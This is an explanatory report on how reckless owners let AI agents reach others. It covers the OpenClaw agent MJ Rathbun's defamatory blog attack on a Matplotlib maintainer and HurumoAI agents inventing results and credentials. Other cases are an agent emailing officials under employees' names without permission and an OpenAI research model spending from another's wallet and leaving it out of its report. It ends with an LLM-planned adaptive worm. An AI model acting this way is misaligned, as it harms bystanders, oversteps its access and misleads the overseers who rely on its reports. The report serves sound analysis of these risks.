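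Individual approvals may not add much protection. *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports a 93% approval rate in Claude Code. That could mean nearly all the proposed actions were fine, or that people had stopped reading them.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, at least 60 times the median. Three months earlier, that threshold was under 25 minutes. The median hardly changed over the same period, so typical users did not obviously follow the boldest ones, although an influx of beginners could hide a change among existing users.

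The longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out. From this and other data, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is good evidence for the optimists about most users of this product, but weaker evidence about the few with the longest turns, who were moving further ahead of the rest.

An agent that works for a long time is not necessarily doing anything risky. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, on scales from 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. An agent can spend 45 minutes rewriting a copy of some code without hurting anyone, but it can do harm in seconds by deleting an inbox.

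In the same sample, about 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, and these included ordinary ones such as e-mailing a customer. Humans seemed to be involved in 67% of actions in the most complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest. Anthropic considers these last two figures upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

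Anthropic's method can miss the most unusual users because it groups similar actions and drops any group with too few customers. It also covers only Anthropic's own models. Someone who runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model behind a home firewall doesn't appear in Anthropic's data or the internet scans, and appears in the Reddit study only if they post about it. Researchers therefore know least about users like this, whom no provider can cut off.

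The measurements are also getting old, because they end in early 2026 and agents have become much more capable since then. In a later Anthropic analysis, with data up to April, Claude Code use averaged 20 hours a week.

### Companies and governments that hold back

Organisations that use agents in their own operations seem to be more careful. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that these agents tend to be simple and to work under human supervision. The survey predates OpenClaw's rise, so it can't show whether companies have since loosened their rules to keep up with bolder users.

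Some institutions banned OpenClaw. On 11 March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing it on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report that CyberDesserts cites. The restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks. Bank employees had to declare any existing installations for a security review, which suggests that officials expected some employees had already installed it.

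Around the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw, so China had both the strictest and the most relaxed attitudes to the program. About half of the 63,070 exposed installations at the end of March were on the servers of three Chinese cloud providers, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts attributes these to developers and start-ups, which the ban did not cover.

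Bans on tools like OpenClaw are also hard to enforce. SecurityScorecard warns that employees and suppliers experiment with them without approval, much as doctors use chatbots their hospital never bought. If an employee runs OpenClaw on a private cloud account and gives it work passwords, a scan of the company's network will not find it. An employee of a bank or a power company may also be able to give it access to much more than a hobbyist at home could.

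## A hobbyist's agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Users download the library about 130 million times a month. The agent's owner was an anonymous hobbyist with no known quarrel with the project. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three follow-up posts, Shambaugh pieced together what had happened.

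### From a rejected change to a public attack

Anyone can propose a change to Matplotlib by opening a pull request on GitHub, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or closes. Coding agents have made proposals very easy to produce, but reviewing them still takes up volunteers' time. Matplotlib therefore requires new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. Jehudi (2026) reproduces the policy's text from that month in a mailing-list debate over whether another project should copy it. The policy also forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Jehudi thought this ban too strict, because people who write their own code may want AI to explain it to reviewers, especially if English isn't their first language.

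The change was tiny. Shambaugh had noticed that Matplotlib could replace one function with a faster equivalent, and had spent longer measuring and describing the improvement than it would have taken to make it. The maintainers labelled the task a "good first issue", which they keep for beginners who want to learn how the project works.

The agent, MJ Rathbun, took on the task on 10 February. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, it first ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, without testing the result. That broke the build, so it cut the change to nine replacements in four files. It reported a 36% speed-up, from about 21 to 13 millionths of a second.

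Shambaugh closed the request and explained that the task was meant for human contributors. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's log, lists what the agent did next. It used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's past work and found a 25% speed-up that the project had accepted. It then wrote a blog post calling the rejection hypocritical and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted the comment and tried again.

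The roughly 1,100-word post accused Shambaugh of prejudice, attributed the decision to insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It also used personal information from elsewhere on the web. The log included plans to watch for a reply later and perhaps appeal to the other maintainers.

About a day later, according to heise online's *WTF*, the agent published an apology, admitting it had crossed a line and promising to read projects' guidelines more carefully. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

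The agent had demanded that people judge its code on merit. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worthwhile, so Shambaugh says they would not have merged the change anyway.

### What the owner had handed over

The agent ran for another six days before its owner contacted Shambaugh and described the project as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in such software, fix them and open pull requests. The owner had told it to set its own timed reminders to check for mentions, look for new projects and respond to comments. It also had to set up a website and blog often about its work, so the owner could read the blog instead of getting messages.

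The owner described supervising the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to the attack, the owner told it to act more professionally.

The owner ran the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own accounts, so it could not leak the owner's personal data. This is close to what a security guide would recommend, but it did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only public information to research him and had to have permission to post to do its job. Least privilege, the practice of giving software only the access it needs, protects other people only if unsupervised publishing is treated as a form of access to restrict.

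OpenClaw agents also have an instruction file, SOUL.md, that describes their personality. Shambaugh published the owner's copy, which includes "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down" and encourages strong opinions and free speech. Its one real rule is not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

The file contains no jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that people use to get round a model's safety training. Shambaugh thought the most remarkable thing about the file was how ordinary it was. The agent may have written part of it, because OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to edit the text as it learns. The owner said they didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

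### How much a person steered it

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person was pretending to be one. The last possibility is not far-fetched, since an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

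GitHub's records are strong evidence against a human posing as an AI agent. Shambaugh used them to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. The long posts also appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

These records don't show whether the owner ordered the attack, though, because a single short message would have been enough and would have left no trace on GitHub. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case on 12 February, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but pointed out that it is trivial to prompt an agent to behave this way. The owner's statement is some evidence that the agent acted alone. So is the agent's behaviour, because it apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll is unlikely to have wanted. But the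 owner is anonymous, had good reason to play down their part, and could have invented the account. The 75% estimate is a careful guess by the person who was attacked.

Shambaugh argues that whether the owner ordered the attack matters less than people think, since a tool for easy, untraceable harassment is as worrying as software that attacks people who obstruct it. But the question does matter for the delegation check. If the owner ordered the attack, the approvals that a careful user keeps switched on would not have stopped it, because the owner would have approved it. If the agent acted alone, the owner could probably have prevented the attack by reading each post before publication.

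### What a few free accounts could do

The agent had no bank card, no access to anyone's private files and no special permissions on GitHub. It did everything with GitHub's free tools, including hosting its blog. Any person could have opened the same accounts and written the same post, so the agent had no more power than its owner. The owner gained the agent's labour, since a human would have had to care enough about a speedup of a few microseconds to spend an evening researching a stranger.

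The attack failed to get the agent's code into Matplotlib. A later version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* still bars agents from posting issues, pull requests or comments, and asks every contributor to disclose any use of AI. The maintainers could keep the code out because they control what goes into the library, but they had no control over a blog on another website or the agent's approaches to other projects.

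The attack worked better as an attempt to damage Shambaugh's reputation. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online comments sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The estimate is informal and comes from the target, but it is believable because checking the agent's claims took far more effort than reading them. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It admitted this and withdrew the article.

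Shambaugh suffered most of the harm, including hours spent writing a reply that same day. Few people would have been as well prepared. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw worked, had removed personal details from the sites that sell them, and recognised that the author was an agent, so didn't fear an obsessive stranger. The owner lost almost nothing and, as quoted by The Decoder, apologised if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

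Shambaugh thinks the right response is terror, because a later agent might find something embarrassing about its target and use it for blackmail. One person with a hundred agents could harass thousands. Nothing in the episode rules this out, and the models have improved a great deal since. Evidence that such harassment has become common is harder to find. Matias (2026), who also expects more harassment by agents, was still asking on Mastodon in November 2026 whether anyone was collecting examples, and linked to this episode.

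Nobody forced the agent to stop. Shambaugh could have sought to have it banned from the project immediately but didn't, partly to see how the unusual situation would develop, and later asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The agent became inactive on GitHub only after its owner came forward and Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

### Why the owner was hard to find

Nobody has to register to run OpenClaw, and Moltbook required only an unverified account on the social network X. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If one company had noticed the attack and cut the agent off, the agent could still have used the other companies' models.

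Shambaugh says it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent is running on. That is true for a volunteer with no legal powers, but a court could probably have ordered GitHub or the model companies to hand over any sign-up and payment records they held. Few people would pay for legal action over a blog post. The companies would also have had much less information about an owner who used a throwaway email address and ran an open-weight model at home.

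So Shambaugh had to appeal to the owner's conscience, and asked anyone who came forward to prove their claim by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. This test can confirm that someone controls an account, but it doesn't reveal their identity. The owner showed that they could post to the agent's blog. Shambaugh also found a few clues to their location and background, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

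### Who would be liable

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) lists three essential elements: a principal delegates a goal, the agent chooses the method, and the consequences bind the principal. The article argues that OpenClaw satisfies all three. MJ Rathbun easily satisfies the first two. The third is harder to apply, because the article's argument concerns e-mails and transactions in the principal's name, and this agent used its own name. Until the owner came forward, there was no known principal for the consequences to bind.

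If a court treated the agent like a human employee, it would ask whether the attack was part of the job. The owner could say the job was fixing bugs, but had also told the agent to blog about its work and answer comments as it liked. The attack consisted of a blog post about its work and a comment linking to that post. A human employee who defames someone can be sued along with the employer, but software can't be sued because it has no legal personhood, as Bloomberg Government notes. It also has no assets to pay damages.

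A court could also drop the analogy and treat the agent as a tool that its owner used carelessly, which seems to fit a hobbyist better. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, ask whether a user can escape responsibility by pointing to the system's autonomy. That defence looks weak for a careless user of a tool, because the user chose the autonomy. Both "You respond, dont ask me" and the six days would be evidence against the owner. An operator can also turn an agent off, though a comment from the agent's account argued that an operator can do little to correct one beyond adding a note to its instructions.

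Even so, Shambaugh might not have won much. Calling someone insecure is mostly opinion, so a defamation claim would have had to rest on the invented details. The damage was also limited. Criminal law would apply to even fewer such owners. As a commenter on Shambaugh's blog pointed out, blackmail requires intent, and someone who only told an agent to fix bugs has none.

### Tying agents to their owners

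Shambaugh wants agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, owners to be liable for what their agents do, and platforms to be required to enforce these rules. Others had also noticed the identification problem. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that today's log-in systems are designed as if an identifiable human were behind every action online. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) explains why ordinary accounts don't solve the problem. The keys that programs use to log in usually identify a user or device to one service, but they can't link an agent's activity across services, and any attacker can copy an AI system's name.

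A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would start to build an alternative. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the standards agency NIST would choose or develop ways to check an agent's identity, whether it is registered and what its user has authorised, and ways for users to withdraw that authority. A workshop proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers would use IDs to tie agents to humans while collecting as little personal data as possible. The IDs are meant to keep track of agents that split into new versions or copy themselves exactly.

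Tracing gets harder when several systems share the work. Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers are planning for a single agent, while companies already sell systems in which one agent hands parts of a task to others, often built by different firms. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before the harms reach court. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar point about working out which AI did what, when the user may be only vaguely aware that anything happened. MJ Rathbun was a simpler case, with one owner and one set of accounts, although it ran on several models.

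GitHub could have contacted the agent's owner on the first day if the agent had carried an ID that led to them. But someone who runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model on their own machine can leave the ID out. Shambaugh admits that the big AI companies' restrictions will not help with such models. An ID issued by those companies would not help either.

A platform could still turn away agents without an ID if it could recognise them as agents. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise because it presented itself as an AI, and its code was rejected for that reason. If labelled agents face more restrictions than unlabelled ones, the owners who most need watching have a reason to pass their agents off as people. GitHub could look for accounts that stay active for 59 hours without a break, but an owner can limit an OpenClaw agent to working hours. A stricter platform could check the identity of every user,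 but human contributors would lose their anonymity, and the check would not apply to a blog on the owner's own server.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, discusses no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without first establishing who was to blame. Such a scheme could compensate someone in Shambaugh's position even if the agent's owner never came forward, but someone else would have to fund it.

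## Agents with wallets, and whether their reach ends with the owner's money

MJ Rathbun relied on free accounts, but most of what an agent might do costs money. Somebody has to pay for the model, the goods the agent buys and the people who help it. If the owner pays for everything, a reckless hobbyist can create only a small agent, because hobbyists have small budgets. Most budgets big enough for a large agent belong to organisations with more to lose. On this view, bold users might still cause bad accidents, but they couldn't set the overall level of AI power.

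An empty account also stops an agent that nobody is watching. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a startup with agents. He told Greenberg (2026), in *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?*, that they would keep answering each other until they used up their platform's credits.

But the argument assumes that the agent can't add to its owner's budget. An agent might receive gifts, earn money, persuade other people to spend theirs, direct hired staff, use its owner's reputation, or take what belongs to someone else. Agents have done all of these at least once, though perhaps none has earned enough to support itself.

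### A chatbot that became rich on paper

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, an AI enthusiast from New Zealand, launched a website on which two modified copies of Claude Opus talked to each other without end. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events, describes how he then trained a copy of Llama, an open-weight model, on about 500 of the strangest conversations and a paper about religions made up by AI. The paper's main example was a religion based on an obscene internet image known as goatse. From 17 June the new model posted on X as Truth Terminal, and within weeks it was promoting the "Goatse Singularity".

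Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, noticed the posts and offered the bot money. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it lost the ability to earn. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July 2024.

On 10 October the bot posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user connected it with GOAT, a new cryptocurrency named after the species. Early the next morning Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and 12 minutes later it said yes. Traders rushed to buy GOAT. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* puts the coin's total value at $225 million within days, and by November it had passed $1 billion. The coins allocated to the bot were worth over $1 million,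 according to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

Ayrey admitted that neither the bot nor its owner created GOAT, and Protos cited this to correct a popular story that the AI had launched the coin itself with Andreessen's backing. Andreessen's bitcoin went to Ayrey's wallet, and The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that Ayrey also controlled the bot's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. (Ayrey personally held another 1.25 million GOAT, then worth $490,000, and reported making no trades.) So the bot could not have bought its processor without Ayrey's help. Its million dollars was also partly notional, since selling a large amount of such a coin tends to push the price down.

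It is harder to tell who approved the posts. Ayrey told The Defiant that the bot "writes all of its own tweets", but he told Agnew that he selected among branches of the model's output and picked out the salient parts. Both accounts can be true if the model wrote several versions and Ayrey chose between them. In that case, some of the bot's success came from its owner's good sense of what spreads online.

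The argument from resources survives this case, because everything legally belonged to Ayrey and the bot never had more than its owner did. But the argument is much less comforting when an agent can make its owner richer. Ayrey didn't have Andreessen's $50,000 or the bot's coins when the project began, and got them because of what the bot posted. The owner's initial bank balance is therefore a poor predictor of how far such an agent will reach.

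The bot also influenced money that neither it nor Ayrey ever held. On 21 October it briefly endorsed another coin, $Russell, and the price rose by 30% within hours, according to the *Truth Terminal* reconstruction. Few markets are as easy to move. People buy joke cryptocurrencies largely because they expect other people to notice them, so a post by a famous bot is a reason to buy.

### A startup with one human founder

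Ratliff's startup, HurumoAI, is a better guide to what an ordinary user could expect. He began building it in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, using Lindy AI, a platform for making AI employees. Five agents filled the jobs: a co-chief executive called Kyle, heads of marketing, technology and human resources, and a junior sales associate (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*).

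Ratliff wanted his AI agents to be as autonomous as possible. In Feltman's podcast episode *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he told the journalist Kendra Pierre-Louis that they could send e-mails, post on Slack, and make phone and video calls. They could also search the web, write documents and code, and set up their own LinkedIn profiles. But they did nothing unless something triggered them, such as a calendar alert or an incoming message, and once started, they often kept going too long.

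With a lot of structure, they produced a working prototype within three months. Their app, Sloth Surf, is for people about to waste time online. The user names the distraction, and an agent looks at it for them and e-mails a summary.

Ratliff estimated that the agents made up about 10% of what they reported. The head of technology once announced a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle invented a Stanford degree and an investment of at least a million dollars. Each agent kept its memories in a document, so it later treated inventions recorded there as facts.

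The company's spending was modest. Shell Game's *Launch* (2026), an episode of Ratliff's podcast about the project, mentions a bill of nearly $1,000 a month for Lindy. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged over 150 messages planning it and used up $30 of credits in two hours. At that rate, they would have spent the equivalent of the monthly bill in under three days.

No new money came in. Kyle, an AI agent, compiled a list of more than 100 investors and wrote to them, a job that Ratliff says an agent can finish in 15 minutes. A few investors replied, and all turned the company down. One agreed to a video call, found an AI there instead of a founder, called this disrespectful and left. Lindy's chief executive, who had asked to speak to Kyle as one of the platform's top users, also cut the call short on discovering that Kyle was an agent. LinkedIn quickly banned four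 of the agents, and banned Kyle after the agent had gained over 300 connections.

Ratliff's own reputation did help. The app had a couple of hundred users in early November 2025 and 2,000 by the middle of the month, after his podcast came out and news outlets covered the company. Truth Terminal had benefited similarly from Andreessen's fame. Both projects were also among the first of their kind, an advantage that later startups with AI chief executives won't have. An owner with no audience would probably get results closer to Kyle's with the investors.

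### Can an agent pay its own way?

Earnings would do more than gifts to free an agent from its owner's budget, because earnings can continue. An agent that starts with a budget B, costs c a month to run and earns a smaller amount e a month can run for B/(c − e) months. With $12,000 and costs of $1,000 a month, an agent that earns nothing lasts a year, one that earns $900 a month lasts ten years, and one that earns $1,000 a month never runs out of money.

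Above that point, the starting budget affects only how quickly the agent grows. If it makes a 5% profit each month and reinvests everything, it takes nearly eight years to turn $1,000 into $100,000. At 20%, it takes just over two. Such growth would be hard to sustain because a good line of business has only so many customers. The owner could also empty the account, or a bank could refuse the payments. Still, a small difference in an agent's skill at business could matter far more than a large difference in its starting budget.

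Some of the best evidence on whether agents can reach that point comes from Andon Labs, which puts them in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. In 2025 it helped set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents were good at small tasks but weak at long-term planning, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* mentions another vending business that lost more than $1,000.

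Despite these losses, Andon Labs went from having agents run a single vending machine to having them run whole shops and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). For its San Francisco shop, the founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave an agent called Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. A cautious owner would have waited for a profitable vending machine first, but Andon Labs wants to find the failures before other people hand over businesses in earnest.

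Luna seems better with money than the agents before it. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that the vending machine agents didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying, whereas Luna has a better grasp of how much money it has. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the agent after 13 days, says that revenue was growing, though it concedes that novelty brings customers in only once. This is weak evidence, because revenue can grow while a shop loses money, and 13 days is a small part of a three-year lease. Luna also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, so its claims about the accounts aren't very reliable.

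None of these businesses is known to have covered its own costs over a sustained period. But their agents ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and Luna's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not the strongest available even then. The results are good evidence of what agents could earn in 2025 and early 2026, but weaker evidence of what they could earn now.

### Hired people and the owner's good name

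An AI agent can get physical work done by directing people. Luna's shop has human employees, and so does a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs put under another agent, Mona. But the café's staff formally work for Andon Labs, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* explains, so their livelihoods don't depend on Mona's judgement alone.

HurumoAI's agents were poor managers. An AI video avatar interviewed applicants for an internship, all of whom knew they would be working with agents. The agents gave the intern tasks and forgot they had set them. The head of marketing eventually fired her by voicemail, then contacted her on Slack as if she still worked there.

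Better managers than these would still need money for wages, so hiring widens what an agent can do but doesn't get round the limit of the owner's budget. Free help gets round that limit, and Truth Terminal had plenty of it. The traders who created and promoted GOAT worked for nothing because they hoped to profit themselves. Ayrey also told Agnew that the bot's humour had persuaded its own operator to act on its behalf.

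An agent can use a person's good name without spending any money. Mona e-mailed the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. Nobody had given it permission to use either name, and a spending limit could not have prevented this.

An owner's name also makes credit possible. A landlord who would never rent to an agent will rent to the company behind it, as Luna's three-year lease shows. The founders signed that lease themselves. But an agent with access to its owner's mailbox could order goods on account or agree to a contract, and so commit the owner to paying more than the owner has, even if the agent's debit card has a limit.

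### Taking what belongs to someone else

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an October 2026 OpenAI report on a research model that used someone else's test-network wallet without permission to finish a task. The tokens had little real-world value, but the model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit three months later.

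This barely counts as theft, but it matters here because the task came with no budget and the model treated that as an obstacle to get around. Under the argument from resources, an agent with no money should be the safest case. OpenAI also keeps detailed logs and employs people to read them. A hobbyist who knows only what the agent reports, as MJ Rathbun's owner largely did, would probably never have found out.

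One case involving nearly worthless tokens can't show how often agents would take real money, or whether they would get away with it. Banks look for fraud and can often reverse a payment, while a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. An agent that took over other people's computers would gain processing power as well as money, and would no longer need its owner to pay for a server.

### What a hobbyist's budget buys

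OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That is about $50,000 over 21 working days, or roughly 50 times HurumoAI's monthly bill for its five agents.

| Sum | Days of AI use by OpenAI's median researcher |
|---|---|
| HurumoAI's monthly bill, nearly $1,000 | less than half a day |
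| Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal, $50,000 | 21 |
| Luna's starting money, $100,000 | 42 |
| Truth Terminal's coins, over $1 million on paper | over 400 |

HurumoAI is only one small user, and it spends fairly freely. Ratliff says the company "stumbled into" paying that much. OpenAI's own costs are probably below list prices, but the gap is still large enough to support part of the reassuring argument. A hobbyist can't compete with a well-funded laboratory on tasks that need a great deal of AI work, such as testing thousands of ideas for a better model. A gift the size of Andreessen's would pay HurumoAI's bill for more than four years, but would cover one OpenAI researcher's AI use for only about a month.

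The same figures count against another part of the argument, the hope that people with large budgets are careful. The model that spent from a stranger's wallet belonged to OpenAI. Andon Labs gave its agent $100,000 to see what would go wrong. A large budget gives an organisation more to lose, but it also lets it run bolder experiments.

Money is also a weak limit on cheap harms. The post attacking Scott Shambaugh cost very little to write, and a bigger budget would hardly have made it worse. An owner who runs an open-weight model at home pays only for a computer and electricity, so the agent has no credits to run out of. It can keep trying for months at almost no extra cost, which makes even a low success rate worth something. Kyle's pitches to investors failed, but they took so little effort that Kyle could have sent thousands more.

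Counting reckless users by income would also miss employees who connect agents to their work accounts, because the access they give the agents doesn't depend on their salaries.

An owner's money limits some kinds of reach much better than others. It is a fairly strong limit on anything that takes sustained spending, such as running hundreds of agents, stocking a shop or paying staff, as long as the agent earns less than it costs. It does little to limit persuasion, impersonation or theft. Gifts have once taken an agent far beyond what its owner's money allowed, under conditions that few owners could repeat. On the evidence so far, most reckless users with little money do get agents with little reach, but this depends on the agents being bad at business, which is not the result of anyone's caution.

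## Software that spreads by itself, from the Morris worm to AI worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other machines without anyone's help. Its author needs to supply only the first machine, because later copies run on other people's computers. A worm therefore avoids the limit that a small budget puts on most agents, and it is the strongest precedent for one person's choice reaching everyone. Robert Tappan Morris was 22 when he released one in 1988, and the three people who wrote the Mirai worm in 2016 were even younger. In 2026 researchers built a worm that uses a language model to decide how to attack each machine.

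### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the aim was to show how weak network security was at the time. Morris wanted the program to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. It had no code for deleting files.

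Morris set the copying rate too high. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. Morris worried that administrators would set their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he programmed the worm to ignore that answer one time in seven. But copies checked the same machines far more often than he had expected. A machine that received 70 checks, for example, would end up running about ten extra copies. Computers at universities and research centres slowed severely or crashed. A trial on a few isolated machines would probably have exposed the problem.

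When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help, and by then Morris had no more control over the worm than anyone else.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, but nobody counted them. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, wrote in *The Submarine* (2005) that he was there when someone made up the figure by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. The cost is just as uncertain, and in 1989 the US General Accounting Office gave a range from $100,000 to $10 million.

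The outbreak was over within days. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue who analysed the worm that month, reported that by about five the next morning a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to stop it. The worm was easier to stop because it ran on only two types of computer, with one family of operating systems, and had only a few fixed ways to break in. Once administrators closed those, it had no other way to spread. Shutting down a machine also killed the copies running on it. The copying error helped too, because it made the worm impossible to overlook. A version that worked as Morris intended might have lasted much longer.

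A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause damage, but the appeals court held that they only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access. That rule covers a person who releases a worm and misjudges what it will do, but it may not cover the owner of an agent that breaks into a computer nobody told it to enter.

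The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University before the end of the year. During the outbreak, some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from instructions for fixing the problem. CERT gave administrators a central place to report attacks and get advice.

### Mirai, 2016

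Mirai infected cheap devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. It searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried about 60 default username and password combinations. Many owners had never changed the defaults, and some devices made it hard to do so. Its creators used the infected devices as a botnet to flood websites with traffic until they went offline.

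In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed the botnet's growth from scans and other network records. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes in the early hours. It then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices before peaking at about 600,000 in November 2016.

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, who wrote Mirai, had started out attacking rival servers for the video game Minecraft. At the end of September 2016 Jha published the source code on a hacking forum, apparently to make it harder to prove who had written it. Three weeks later, other people used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and much of the United States lost access to Twitter, Netflix and Reddit for hours. In November another user, Daniel Kaye, made a misjudgement rather like Morris's. He tried to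 take over a new kind of router but broke the routers by accident, knocking about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline.

Mirai's authors pleaded guilty in December 2017 and received probation, partly because they helped the FBI with other cases. But others already had copies of the code, and its descendants have circulated ever since. In December 2025 the Chinese security laboratory XLab described Kimwolf, a botnet of about 1.8 million Android devices, mostly TV boxes, whose early versions reused code from one of these descendants.

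Mirai had limits too. It could infect only devices that used a password on its fixed list, so its growth slowed once it had found most of them. It ran in a device's temporary memory, so a restart removed it, although the device could be reinfected within minutes if its password was unchanged. Botnets built from the published code also competed for the same devices. The infected devices were controlled from a small number of servers, which investigators could find and block. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues could see only about 100,000 infected devices.

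The clean-up never finished because most owners, unlike the administrators of 1988, did not know that anything was wrong. A camera keeps working normally while it attacks a website. Everyone else's safety depended on the least careful owners and manufacturers, as in any weakest-link problem.

### A worm that works out its own way in

Both worms relied on methods their creators had chosen in advance. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that instead plans its attack for each machine. It examines the machine, identifies likely weaknesses, tries an attack and revises the plan if the attack fails.

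The prototype uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The surrounding software breaks an attack into stages, records what has failed and supplies reference material that such a small model would lack. If the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it can start another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to the machines with GPUs.

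The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines that included office computers, servers and small connected devices. On average it found the weakness in 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. (The paper says the worm fully controlled 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines are 70% of the network and 73.8% of those whose weakness it had found.) In some runs it reached seven generations, each copied from the one before.

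Only 44% of attempts to take control succeeded. The failures usually came from faulty code, even though the model had the right idea. The worm made up for this by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 90% of the time. The attempts were clearly not that independent, since about 12 machines were still free of the worm after a week, but retrying helped it spread much further.

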